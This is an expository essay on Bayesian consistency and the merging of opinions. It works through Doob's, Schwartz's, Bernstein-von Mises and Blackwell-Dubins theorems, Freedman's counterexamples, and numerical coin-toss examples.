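Savage's 1954 result about evidence and priors covers a finite list of hypotheses. *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (2012) states the result's two conditions. The investigators must agree on which hypotheses have probability 0, and they must agree on the likelihoods. The likelihoods must differ from one hypothesis to another and treat the observations as independent and identically distributed, like tosses of one coin. If the true hypothesis is on the list and has a positive prior, its posterior approaches 1 almost surely under the distribution that generates the data.

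Take a coin whose chance of heads is 0.75, and let the only rival hypothesis be 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, a head adds 0.405 and a tail subtracts 0.693. The average toss therefore adds

$$0.75\times0.405-0.25\times0.693=0.131.$$

An observer whose prior on the truth is 1 in 1,000 starts with log odds of −6.9. The expected log odds reach 0, which means even odds, after 6.9/0.131, or about 53 tosses. With a prior of 1 in a million, this takes about 106 tosses. The table shows the posterior probability of the truth when exactly three quarters of the tosses land heads.

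| Tosses | Heads | Prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| 60 | 45 | 0.72 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.998 | 0.32 |
| 120 | 90 | 0.9998 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 150 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

Results vary from run to run, but with enough tosses the variation hardly matters. If only 138 of the 200 tosses land heads, which is two standard deviations below the average, the observer who started at 1 in 1,000 still ends with odds of about 430 to 1 in favor of the truth.

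The figure 0.131 is an example of a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a data law $Q$ and a rival $R$, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,R)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)},$$

which is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of $Q$ when $Q$ generates the data. It is never negative. Since $\ln y\le y-1$, we have $-D=\sum Q\ln(R/Q)\le\sum(R-Q)\le0$, and $D$ is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. By the law of large numbers, the log odds on the truth against each rival grow roughly like $nD$. With finitely many rivals, the truth eventually outweighs all of them together.

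How long this takes depends heavily on how similar the hypotheses are. If the rival is 0.74 instead of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.00026, and an observer who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 26,000 tosses to reach even odds. That is 500 times as many as with a rival of 0.5. Making the prior a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of tosses.

### A limit on the total forecasting error

We can drop the requirement of a finite list if we ask about forecasts. Let $P$ be the observer's predictive distribution, and let $w$ be the prior probability of the true data law $Q$. With this grain of truth, the ratio $P/Q$ never falls below $w$ for any string of results. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for each result given the earlier ones, so

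$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{Q(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})}{P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})}=\ln\frac{Q(x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)}\le\ln\frac1w.$$

Now average both sides over the strings that $Q$ generates. Each term on the left becomes an expected divergence $D_t$ between the true probabilities for the next result and the observer's forecast of it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}E_Q[D_t]\le\ln\frac1w.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound covers an infinite sequence of observations. It is 6.9 for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 for a prior of 1 in a million. In the two-coin example, the error comes from the observer's early forecasts, which are almost exactly 0.5. Each adds 0.131 to the error, so 53 tosses add 6.9.

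Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, uses the bound to limit how often forecasts can be badly wrong. For a coin, $D_t$ is at least twice the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the truth, the expected number of tosses on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most $6.9/(2\times0.1^2)$, or about 345. Hutter also bounds the number of extra mistakes an observer should expect from acting on the forecasts instead of the true chance. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.75 will guess heads every time and should expect 250 mistakes in 1,000 tosses. An observer with the same prior of 1 in 1,000 on the truth should expect at most about 90 more, whatever other hypotheses they consider.

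*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) extends the argument to data from any source. The observer's total expected loss exceeds that of any single hypothesis on the list by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is now the prior of that hypothesis.

However, the bound does not restrict when the errors happen. Suppose the observer also takes seriously the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.75 for a million tosses and 0.5 after that. The first million tosses cannot change the odds between this hypothesis and the truth, because both give every result the same probability. An observer who strongly favours the hypothesis may forecast very well during those tosses and make most of their errors afterwards. Savage's assumption of identically distributed tosses excludes such hypotheses.

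### Lévy's and Doob's theorems

Observers 1 and 2 have smooth priors, so $w$ is 0 for every exact chance of heads and the bound is infinite. Two more general theorems apply to them, and both use martingales. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example.

A Bayesian's credences are also a martingale under the Bayesian's own probabilities. Someone who gives equal credence to a coin's chance of heads being 0.75 or 0.5 has a probability of 0.625 for heads. Their credence in 0.75 will rise to 0.6 after a head and fall to 1/3 after a tail. Its expected value is $0.625\times0.6+0.375\times1/3=0.5$, the same as their current credence. They expect to learn something from the toss, but they don't expect their credence to rise or fall on average.

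Such a sequence cannot keep swinging up and down. Suppose the credence is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. A trader buys a ticket when the price falls to 30 cents or less, sells it when the price reaches 60 cents or more, and repeats. Each completed round earns at least 30 cents, and a ticket that is never sold loses at most 30 cents. Every trade is fair by the observer's own probabilities, so the expected gain is 0, and the expected number of completed rounds is at most one. The same reasoning works for any two prices, so the credence must converge, except on sequences to which the observer gives probability 0.

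Paul Lévy's upward theorem (1937) shows where the posterior settles. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando explains that a Bayesian who estimates some feature of an infinite sequence is certain that the estimates will converge to its true value. If the feature is whether a hypothesis about the sequence is true, this means that the posterior will tend to 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Roughly, this is because hypotheses about the first $m$ results can approximate any hypothesis about the whole sequence, and the observer eventually learns whether each of these approximations is true.

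Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949 covers hypotheses about a parameter behind the data, such as a coin's chance of heads. Jeffrey Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a complete proof, because Doob published only an outline. The observations must be independent and identically distributed given the parameter, and different parameter values must produce different data laws. Apart from a technical condition on measurability, the theorem requires nothing else. The argument runs as follows:

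1. Imagine drawing the parameter from the prior and then generating data from it. Under this joint distribution, the posterior probability that the parameter lies in a given region is a martingale, so it converges.
2. The limit is the probability of the region given the entire infinite sequence.
3. The entire sequence almost surely reveals the parameter, because the frequencies of events reveal the data law and only one parameter value produces that law.
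4. The limit is therefore 1 if the parameter lies in the region and 0 if it doesn't.

The posterior is therefore consistent for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1, meaning that it concentrates around the true value if that value is in the set. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) adds that the posterior variance of a quantity tends to 0 because the posterior means of the quantity and of its square both converge.

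The third step fails if two parameter values give the data the same probabilities. Suppose a faulty recorder detects each head with an unknown probability and writes down every other toss as tails. The probabilities of the records depend only on the coin's chance of heads multiplied by the recorder's chance of detecting one. No amount of data can separate these two numbers, so the prior always affects what the observer believes about the coin.

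In both theorems, "almost surely" refers to the observer's own probabilities, which limits what the theorems guarantee. Someone who is certain that a 0.65 coin is fair satisfies Doob's conditions, and the theorem correctly implies that their posterior will converge to the truth with probability 1 according to their prior, even though they will be wrong forever. Miller accepts that the theorem is of little use with such a prior, but replies that a well-chosen prior can make the set of possible exceptions very small. If the prior density for a coin is positive at every chance between 0 and 1, the exceptions have a total length of 0, but we still can't tell from the theorem whether 0.65 is one of them.

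Zaffora Blando likewise finds no external guarantee in Lévy's theorem. The theorem does rule out one kind of scepticism, because people whose credences are coherent and countably additive (the proofs need both) cannot doubt that they will learn from experience. Skyrms argued that it makes no sense for them to ask why the real situation lies outside the set of probability 0, because they already believe that it does. Critics have called this certainty arrogant. Someone who wants to check from outside whether the observer is reliable needs a different theorem.

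### Checking convergence from outside

According to Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), the posterior for the coin is consistent at a given chance of heads if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every interval around that chance. As we saw, the priors of observers 1 and 2 both meet this condition at 0.65.

Lorraine Schwartz proved a much more general result in 1965. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes its advantage over Doob's theorem, which is that it guarantees consistency at every point that meets its conditions. Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, states them for independent observations from a data law $Q$ that belongs to the model:

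- For any neighbourhood of $Q$, some statistical test can distinguish $Q$ from everything outside it. As data accumulate, the probability that the test wrongly rejects $Q$ tends to 0, and so does its largest probability of wrongly accepting a distribution outside the neighbourhood.
- For every $\delta>0$, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions $R$ with $D(Q\,\|\,R)<\delta$.

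The posterior probability of every such neighbourhood then tends to 1 almost surely under the data law, which is the guarantee an outsider wants.

The proof compares how fast two contributions to the posterior's denominator shrink. Distributions with divergence below $\delta$ lose likelihood relative to the truth no faster than about $e^{-n\delta}$, so if their total prior probability is $m$, they contribute at least about $me^{-n\delta}$. If a suitable test exists, so does one whose error probabilities shrink exponentially, say like $e^{-n\beta}$, and this limits the contribution of everything outside the neighbourhood to about $e^{-n\beta}$. Choosing $\delta$ smaller than $\beta$ makes the outside share of the posterior at most about $e^{-n(\beta-\delta)}/m$, which tends to 0. The prior affects this bound only through the fixed number $m$.

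For a 0.65 coin, the chances with divergence below 0.01 run from about 0.58 to 0.715. Observer 1's prior gives that range a probability of only 0.0009, but that is enough. For the test, we can check whether the observed frequency is close to 0.65.

The need for a test suggests that convergence is not due to Bayesian updating alone. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) points out that proofs of this kind usually rely on assumptions under which non-Bayesian methods converge too. The posterior converges to the coin's chance of heads largely because the tosses provide enough information to determine it, and the simple proportion of heads converges to it as well.

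### When the prior's influence disappears

Laboratories also need to know whether they can trust a posterior's margin of error. They can use the Bernstein-von Mises theorem to check this for models with finitely many unknown numbers. According to *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008), Laplace obtained the first result about posterior consistency and also found that posteriors tend towards a bell curve. Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises proved versions of the theorem in 1917 and 1931, and Lucien Le Cam later generalised it.

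Kleijn's version requires that the model contain the truth and that the probabilities of the data vary smoothly with the unknown numbers. The data must carry information about each of these numbers, and tests must be able to separate the true values from distant ones. The prior density must be continuous and positive at the truth. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution tends to 0 in probability under the data law as the amount of data grows. This normal distribution is centred on an efficient non-Bayesian estimate, and its width depends on the model and the amount of data, but not on the prior. For $n$ tosses of a coin with probability $p$ of heads, the centre is the observed frequency of heads and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

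The prior loses its influence because the posterior becomes narrow. After $n$ observations, nearly all of the posterior lies within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ of the truth. A smooth prior is almost flat over such a short range, so it multiplies the likelihood of each value there by nearly the same number, which cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1.

A 95% posterior interval therefore becomes an approximate 95% confidence interval. The table shows how often each observer's interval would contain the true chance of heads for a coin where that chance is 0.65. Each interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior on either side.

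| Tosses | Observer 1 | Observer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 87% | 94% |
| 600 | 93% | 95% |

After ten tosses, observer 1's margin of error is correctly calculated but badly misleading, because the prior has pulled the interval too far towards 0. The pull shrinks roughly like $1/n$, while the width of the interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the pull eventually becomes small compared with the width. Kleijn suggests that in simple, well-behaved problems the approximation is reliable after several hundred to several thousand observations, which fits the table.

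This is the best case for treating a posterior as a measurement of a physical quantity, because the posterior gives an estimate and a margin of error that an outsider can check by repeating the experiment. But the smoothness condition excludes some ordinary problems. Suppose we record random waiting times that cannot be shorter than some unknown minimum. The likelihood drops suddenly to 0 for any proposed minimum above the shortest recorded time. Kleijn notes that the posterior here narrows like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and approaches an exponential curve instead of a bell curve. The coverage guarantee also depends on the model being right.

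### Freedman's infinite die

The mathematician David Freedman showed in 1963 that the posterior can fail much more badly when there are infinitely many unknown numbers. His example is a die with faces numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, where we don't know the probability of any face. The true probability of face $i$ is $\frac14\left(\frac34\right)^{i-1}$, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Yet with probability 1 over rolls of the true die, the posterior converges to a different die, on which face $i$ has probability $\frac34\left(\frac14\right)^{i-1}$.

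A simpler prior than Freedman's shows how this can happen. Let $R$ be the wrong die, and let $T_m$ be a version of the true die that never lands above $m$ but has the right relative probabilities for the faces up to $m$. As $m$ grows, the probability that $T_m$ gives to each face approaches the true one. The prior puts probability $1/2$ on $R$ and divides the other half among $T_1,T_2,T_3,\ldots$ in proportion to $e^{-2^m}$. Two dice count as neighbours if they give similar probabilities to the first several faces. Every neighbourhood of the true die therefore contains $T_m$ for all large enough $m$, and so has positive prior probability.

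After 20 rolls, the highest number is typically about 12. A 12 rules out every die from $T_1$ to $T_{11}$, and the prior weight of $T_{12}$ is proportional to $e^{-4096}$. The die $R$ is a poor hypothesis, with a divergence of 2.2 per roll, but 20 rolls reduce its likelihood relative to the truth by a factor of only about $e^{44}$. $R$ is therefore far more probable than any of the remaining good approximations. As rolling continues, the highest number rises by one each time the number of rolls grows by about a third, and each rise doubles the exponent in the prior weight of the remaining approximations. Their weight therefore shrinks faster than this relative likelihood of $R$, and the posterior probability of $R$ tends to 1.

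If we had shared the prior among the $T_m$ in proportion to $2^{-m}$, the weight of $T_{12}$ would have been proportional to 1/4,096. The surviving approximations would have easily outweighed $R$, and the posterior would have converged to the truth. Both priors give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true die. They differ in how they treat faces that rarely come up, which few people have definite opinions about.

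One objection was that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, and that building it required knowing the truth in advance. Diaconis and Freedman admit that Freedman designed these priors "with malice aforethought". But in 1965 Freedman proved that failure is typical in a topological sense. Among all pairs of a true infinite die and a prior, those for which the posterior converges form a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which topologists consider small.

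*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) reports that such examples led to a widespread belief that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many unknowns, and that Schwartz's theorem received little attention at first. Kleijn draws the more encouraging conclusion that Freedman's result shows a condition is missing. This seems right, because a topologically small set can still contain many useful priors, and Freedman had already found some.

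One way to construct a prior is to break a stick of length 1 into random pieces, whose lengths are the probabilities of the faces. Face 1 gets a random share of the stick, face 2 gets a random share of what is left, and so on. The posterior is consistent for every possible die if the shares are independent, each can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and their expected values sum to infinity. Someone with firm opinions about the first hundred faces can include those in the prior and use stick-breaking for the rest. Priors of this kind can approximate any prior.

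### A reasonable prior that never settles

Diaconis and Freedman then found a failure in a problem that resembles ordinary laboratory work. An experimenter measures a quantity $\theta$ repeatedly, and each reading is $\theta$ plus an independent random error. The experimenter knows that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, but nothing else about how the errors are distributed, and wants a prior for $\theta$ and another for the error distribution.

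They use a standard bell curve as the prior for $\theta$ and a Dirichlet prior for the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is a popular choice that extends the Beta distribution to whole probability distributions. It generates random error distributions around a central guess, called the base, which here is a Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy density is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$ and allows for very large errors. They then adjust the random distribution to make it symmetric. The statistician S. R. Dalal had proposed this kind of prior for practical use. Dirichlet priors are consistent for estimating just an unknown distribution.

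Diaconis and Freedman proved that for some smooth, symmetric error distributions the Bayesian estimate of $\theta$ never converges. With a large amount of data, it is off by nearly a fixed amount, too high about half the time and too low the other half. Simple averaging does better, because the average of the readings converges to $\theta$.

The trouble is that a Dirichlet prior almost surely produces a distribution concentrated on separate points, whereas readings from a smooth distribution are all different. In the cases that go wrong, the posterior for $\theta$ ends up behaving almost as if the errors were known to follow the base. An observer who meant to keep an open mind about the errors therefore reasons as if they were Cauchy. For readings $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the weight given to a value of $\theta$ is roughly

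$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+(x_i-\theta)^2}\approx e^{-nH(\theta)},\qquad H(\theta)=E\big[\ln(1+(X-\theta)^2)\big].$$

The posterior concentrates where $H$ is smallest. Suppose $\theta$ is really 0 and each error is 2 or −2 with equal probability. Then $H(0)=\ln5$, but $H$ has its minimum of $\ln4$ at $\theta=\pm\sqrt3$, or about ±1.73. Each reading favours these wrong values over the truth by a factor of 5/4 on average, so after 100 readings the factor is about 5 billion.

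Whether the estimate is near 1.73 or −1.73 depends on which reading has come up more often. A lead of one reading favours the value nearer the more common reading by a factor of about 14, and a lead of two by about 194. As the lead changes, the estimate jumps from one wrong value to the other. Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-point example into a density with three peaks, the tallest at 0. The problem does not arise if the true error density has a single peak and falls steadily on both sides.

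Some critics objected that the prior had ruled out the truth, since a Dirichlet prior almost surely picks a discrete distribution and the true one is smooth. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the prior gives positive probability to every open set of distributions, including those around the true one. They add that it gives probability 0 to each particular distribution, so after any failure someone could find a feature that separates the case that failed from a set of prior probability 1. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the objection also points to what was missing.

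### How near is near enough?

Positive prior probability near the truth was not enough because "near" was defined without regard to likelihoods, which Bayes's theorem uses. In Freedman's problem, two dice count as near each other if they give similar probabilities to the first several faces, even if one rules out a face that the other allows. In the location problem, a distribution with many tiny spikes can be near a smooth one because both give similar averages for any continuous function of the data, but a single reading between the spikes rules out the spiky distribution.

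Schwartz's second condition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each die $T_m$ has an infinite divergence from the truth because it gives probability 0 to faces that will eventually come up. Distributions with separate spikes also have an infinite divergence from a smooth truth. Kleijn notes that the historical counterexamples, including those of Diaconis and Freedman, fail Schwartz's condition.

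Later theorems also specify how much prior probability is needed near the truth. In 2000, Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart showed that the posterior concentrates within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of the truth, where $\varepsilon_n$ is a radius that shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows. Their result requires that good enough tests exist and that the prior gives a suitable neighbourhood of the truth a probability of at least $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$ for some constant $C$. This bound allows the prior probability to get smaller as the neighbourhood shrinks, but not too quickly.

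These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With prior weights proportional to $2^{-m}$, the posterior converges to the true die even though the prior fails Schwartz's condition. Kleijn gives a more natural example, in which the data come from an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. Shifting the interval even slightly rules out some observations that the true interval allows, so the divergence is infinite and no prior can satisfy the condition. Under the usual priors, the posterior still converges to the true interval.

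Convergence also doesn't guarantee a correct margin of error. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* cites a 1999 paper by Freedman showing that the Bernstein-von Mises theorem can fail drastically even in very simple problems with infinitely many parameters. An observer's posterior may then converge to the truth even though its 95% intervals contain the truth much less than 95% of the time.

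Diaconis and Freedman agree that someone who really has a precise prior should use it and need not worry about failures that the prior gives probability 0. But they think people facing many unknowns usually choose their prior's details for mathematical convenience, and those details can dominate the result "no matter how much data you have". They expect similar trouble in problems with many parameters and a large but finite amount of data, although their theorems cover only the infinite limit.

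They recommend a check that even a strict subjectivist could accept. Before using a prior, a person invents some data, calculates the posterior and considers whether they would believe it. Someone who tried this with the location prior and data from the three-peaked density would see the estimate jump between two wrong values, and would probably decide that the prior had never represented their opinion. The check is similar to calibrating a thermometer against a known temperature, but the person has to think of the right data to try.

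## When observers with different priors come to agree

The theorems about consistency compare one observer's posterior with the truth. We can also compare observers 1 and 2 without asking whether either is right. In 1962 the American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a general condition under which people who start with different priors and watch the same data come to make the same forecasts. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe how Bayesians use such results to answer complaints about subjectivity, by arguing that disagreement caused by different priors is temporary. The strength of this reply depends on the condition behind it and on what the observers end up agreeing about.

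### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. After the first $n$ observations, the total variation distance between their forecasts is

$$d_n=\sup_A\big|P(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)\big|,$$

which is the largest disagreement about any event $A$. The theorem is:

> If $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, then $d_n\to0$ $Q$-almost surely.

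When $d_n$ is close to 0, the two forecasts nearly agree about all the events, including heads on the next toss, 600 heads in the next 1,000 tosses, and a long-run frequency of heads below 0.64. The theorem assumes countable additivity. It also requires the conditional forecasts to be genuine probability distributions, which they always are for coin tosses.

$Q$ may be a second observer's predictive distribution. That observer is then certain that the first observer's forecasts will approach their own, and if the two distributions are mutually absolutely continuous, both observers are certain that they will come to agree. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* points out that $Q$ may also be the data law. In that case, the first observer's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1 under that law.

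The words "$Q$-almost surely" matter most when absolute continuity holds in only one direction. QuantEcon gives the example of two observers of a coin. The first, with distribution $P$, has a flat prior over the chance of heads. The second, with distribution $Q$, is certain that the chance is below 1/2 but has no other opinion about it. The distance between their forecasts equals the first observer's credence that the chance is above 1/2. This credence is 0.11 after three heads in ten tosses and 0.89 after seven. The second observer is certain that the distance will tend to 0, but the first gives this a probability of only 1/2, because the distance will tend to 1 if the coin favours heads.

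Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved the converse, that if $d_n\to0$ almost surely under $Q$, then $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Therefore, no weaker condition on the two distributions can guarantee agreement about the whole future.

### Proving the theorem

To keep the notation simple, we assume that $P$ and $Q$ both give positive probability to every finite string of results. The proof tracks how much better one distribution has predicted the data than the other.

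**1. Form the likelihood ratio.** Let

$$Z_n=\frac{Q(x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)}.$$

This is the reciprocal of the ratio we used to test for absolute continuity. A new result $x$ multiplies $Z_n$ by $Q(x\mid\text{past})/P(x\mid\text{past})$. If we average this factor using $P$'s probabilities for $x$, the denominators cancel and leave the sum of $Q$'s probabilities, which is 1. So $Z_n$ is a martingale under $P$.

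**2. Find its limit.** A martingale that never goes below 0 converges, by the same kind of trading argument that we used for credences. $Z_n$ therefore tends to a finite limit $Z$, $P$-almost surely. Since $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, this also happens $Q$-almost surely. Absolute continuity also means that $Z$ converts $P$'s probabilities into $Q$'s:

$$Q(A)=E_P[Z\,1_A]\quad\text{for every event }A.$$

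Here $E_P$ is the expected value under $P$, and $1_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 if it does not.

**3. The limit is positive $Q$-almost surely.** Let $A$ be the event that $Z=0$. The quantity inside the expectation is then always 0, so $Q(A)=0$.

**4. Write the distance as a ratio.** The conversion formula also works after we condition on the first $n$ results, provided we divide by $Z_n$. The difference between the two forecasts of $A$ is therefore

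$$Q(A\mid\text{past})-P(A\mid\text{past})=\frac{E_P[(Z-Z_n)1_A\mid\text{past}]}{Z_n}.$$

To make this as large as possible, let $A$ contain exactly the sequences on which $Z$ exceeds $Z_n$. Given the past, $Z-Z_n$ has an expected value of 0, so its positive and negative parts contribute equally, and each accounts for half of the expected absolute difference. This gives

$$d_n=\frac{E_P\big[|Z-Z_n|\;\big|\;\text{past}\big]}{2Z_n}.$$

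**5. The numerator tends to 0.** Suppose first that $Z$ never exceeds some number $M$. Let $W_m$ be the largest gap between $Z$ and $Z_k$ over all $k\ge m$. Once $n$ is at least $m$, the numerator is at most the expected value of $W_m$ given the past, which tends to $W_m$ by Lévy's theorem. Since $Z_n$ converges to $Z$, we can make $W_m$ as small as we like by choosing a large $m$, so the numerator tends to 0.

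If $Z$ has no upper limit, we cut it off at $M$ and deal with the excess separately. The excess adds at most twice its expected value given the past, and by Lévy's theorem that expected value tends to the actual excess. Because $Z$ is finite, we can choose an $M$ above it, which makes the actual excess 0.

**6. Conclusion.** The numerator tends to 0 and the denominator tends to $2Z$, which is positive $Q$-almost surely, so $d_n\to0$ $Q$-almost surely.

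Ann, for example, gave equal credence to a fair coin and a 0.65 coin. Suppose the coin is the 0.65 one, and let $Q$ be its law. Then $Z$ is 2 on sequences where the frequency of heads tends to 0.65 and 0 on those where it tends to 0.5. After $n$ tosses, $Z_n$ is twice Ann's credence in the 0.65 coin, and $d_n$ simplifies to 1 minus that credence. The distance is 0.5 before the first toss and falls to 0.01 if 65 of the first 100 tosses land heads.

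### How quickly observers 1 and 2 agree

QuantEcon shows that $d_n$ for observers 1 and 2 equals the total variation distance between their posteriors for the coin's chance of heads. An infinite sequence of tosses reveals that chance, so any disagreement about it is also a disagreement about future tosses.

The distance is 0.99 at the start, when observer 1 is 99.6% sure that the long-run frequency of heads will be below 1/2 and observer 2 gives this a probability of 0.4%. After the simulated run of 600 tosses with 386 heads, the distance is 0.23. The observers then disagree most about whether the long-run frequency will be below 0.641. Observer 1 gives this a probability of about 62% and observer 2 about 38%, even though their forecasts of the next toss differ by only 0.01.

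The table shows the average distance for a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, calculated over all possible results.

| Tosses | Gap between forecasts of the next toss | Average distance between the observers' forecasts of the whole future | Distance of either observer from the coin's own law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 1 |
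| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.06 | 1 |

The gap for the next toss shrinks roughly like $7/n$, but the distance for the whole future shrinks only like $5.85/\sqrt n$. The whole-future distance depends on how far apart the two posteriors are relative to their widths, and both posteriors get narrower as the tosses accumulate. The observers need about 700 tosses to bring the next-toss gap below 0.01, and about 340,000 to bring the whole-future distance below 0.01.

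The observers in this table agree because of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not strictly apply, because it allows exceptions with probability 0, and both observers assign probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

To illustrate the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, QuantEcon simulated 80 more runs and drew each coin's chance of heads from observer 1's prior. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The distance was below 0.3 in 14% of the runs after 500 tosses and in 68% after 2,000. The five slowest runs all had coins with a chance of heads below 0.004, a range observer 2 had considered extremely unlikely. A coin with a chance of 0.0016 lands heads about three times in 2,000 tosses. After that result, observer 1 would give heads a probability of 0.0020 on the next toss, and observer 2 would give it 0.0055, a tiny difference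 in absolute terms but nearly three times as high.

Evidence can also make observers disagree more before they come to agree. In another QuantEcon example, one person gives each of five outcomes a probability of 1/5, and another gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The distance between their distributions is 0.2. Suppose they learn that the outcome is one of the first two. One person now gives each of those a probability of 1/2, but the other is certain that it is the second outcome, so the distance rises to 0.5. Before learning whether the outcome is one of the first two, both people expect the distance to rise on average.

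The theorem extends from pairs of observers to some larger groups. Stewart and Nielsen describe a 1990 result by the statisticians Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, which covers every weighted average of a finite number of mutually absolutely continuous distributions. If the members of a community all hold weighted averages of observer 1's and observer 2's priors, no two members can ever be further apart than observers 1 and 2 are, so the limit after the 600 tosses would be 0.23. The result does not extend to every infinite set of distributions. In a community with one member for each of the priors Beta(1,1), Beta(1,2), Beta(1,3) and so on, any two members would eventually agree, but after any number of tosses some members would still be almost certain that the coin hardly ever lands heads.

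### Agreement about the near future

In the last column of the table, the distance from the coin's own law stays at 1 for observers 1 and 2, even though they come to agree with each other about the whole future. It stays there because of one event, a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. No finite number of tosses could show whether that event has happened, so the distance is a poor reason to distrust the observers' forecasts of actual tosses.

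Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied less demanding kinds of agreement in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* because they were interested in infinite games and changing economies. Weak merging requires forecasts to converge over any fixed number of future observations. Huttegger and colleagues use a version that covers only the next observation. The forecasts of observers 1 and 2 weakly merge with the law of the 0.65 coin, because their posteriors concentrate around 0.65.

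The accuracy of the forecasts at a given moment depends on how far ahead they extend. Suppose 6,500 of the first 10,000 tosses land heads. The distances between observer 2's forecasts and the coin's law are then roughly as follows.

| What observer 2 forecasts | Distance from the coin's law |
|---|---|
| The next toss | 0.0002 |
| The next 10,000 tosses | 0.17 |
| The next million tosses | 0.80 |
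| The whole future | 1 |

Over a million tosses, observer 2's remaining uncertainty about the coin matters much more than chance variation in the number of heads. With more data, the forecast for the next million tosses also becomes accurate, but forecasts for some longer run of tosses will still be poor.

Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, weaken the requirement further. They consider only forecasts of the near future and allow occasional bad forecasts, as long as their share of all forecasts tends to zero. Many pairs of distributions agree in this sense without absolute continuity. This agreement would be enough for most practical purposes.

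### Bets that both sides expect to win

Miller and Sanchirico found the usual proof of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem elegant but unintuitive, so they wrote another that uses bets. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that its chance of heads is 0.65. They agree that on every toss the first person will pay the second $5.67 for heads and receive $7.67 for tails. The first person expects to gain

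$$0.5\times\$7.67-0.5\times\$5.67=\$1$$

per toss. The second person expects to gain $0.65\times\$5.67-0.35\times\$7.67$, which is also about $1.

By the law of large numbers, each is certain that their average gain will tend to $1 per toss. One person's gain is the other's loss, so the second person is certain that the first will lose an average of $1 per toss, while the first gives this probability 0. Their distributions therefore cannot be absolutely continuous with respect to each other.

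The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that, under $Q$, the two forecasts have a positive probability of differing by more than some fixed $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. Each time they differ by this much, the observers can make a bet from which each expects to gain one dollar. Miller and Sanchirico choose events that finitely many observations can settle, and wait for one bet to finish before starting the next. No bet requires a payment of more than $2/\varepsilon$ dollars, so a version of the law of large numbers applies. One observer then assigns positive probability to a long-run average that the other assigns probability zero, which contradicts absolute continuity.

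Observers 1 and 2 avoid this contradiction because their disagreement shrinks. After the 600 tosses, both could still expect to win $1 on the next toss, but observer 1 would have to pay about $62 if the coin landed heads and receive about $112 if it landed tails. The stakes would have to keep growing as their forecasts got closer.

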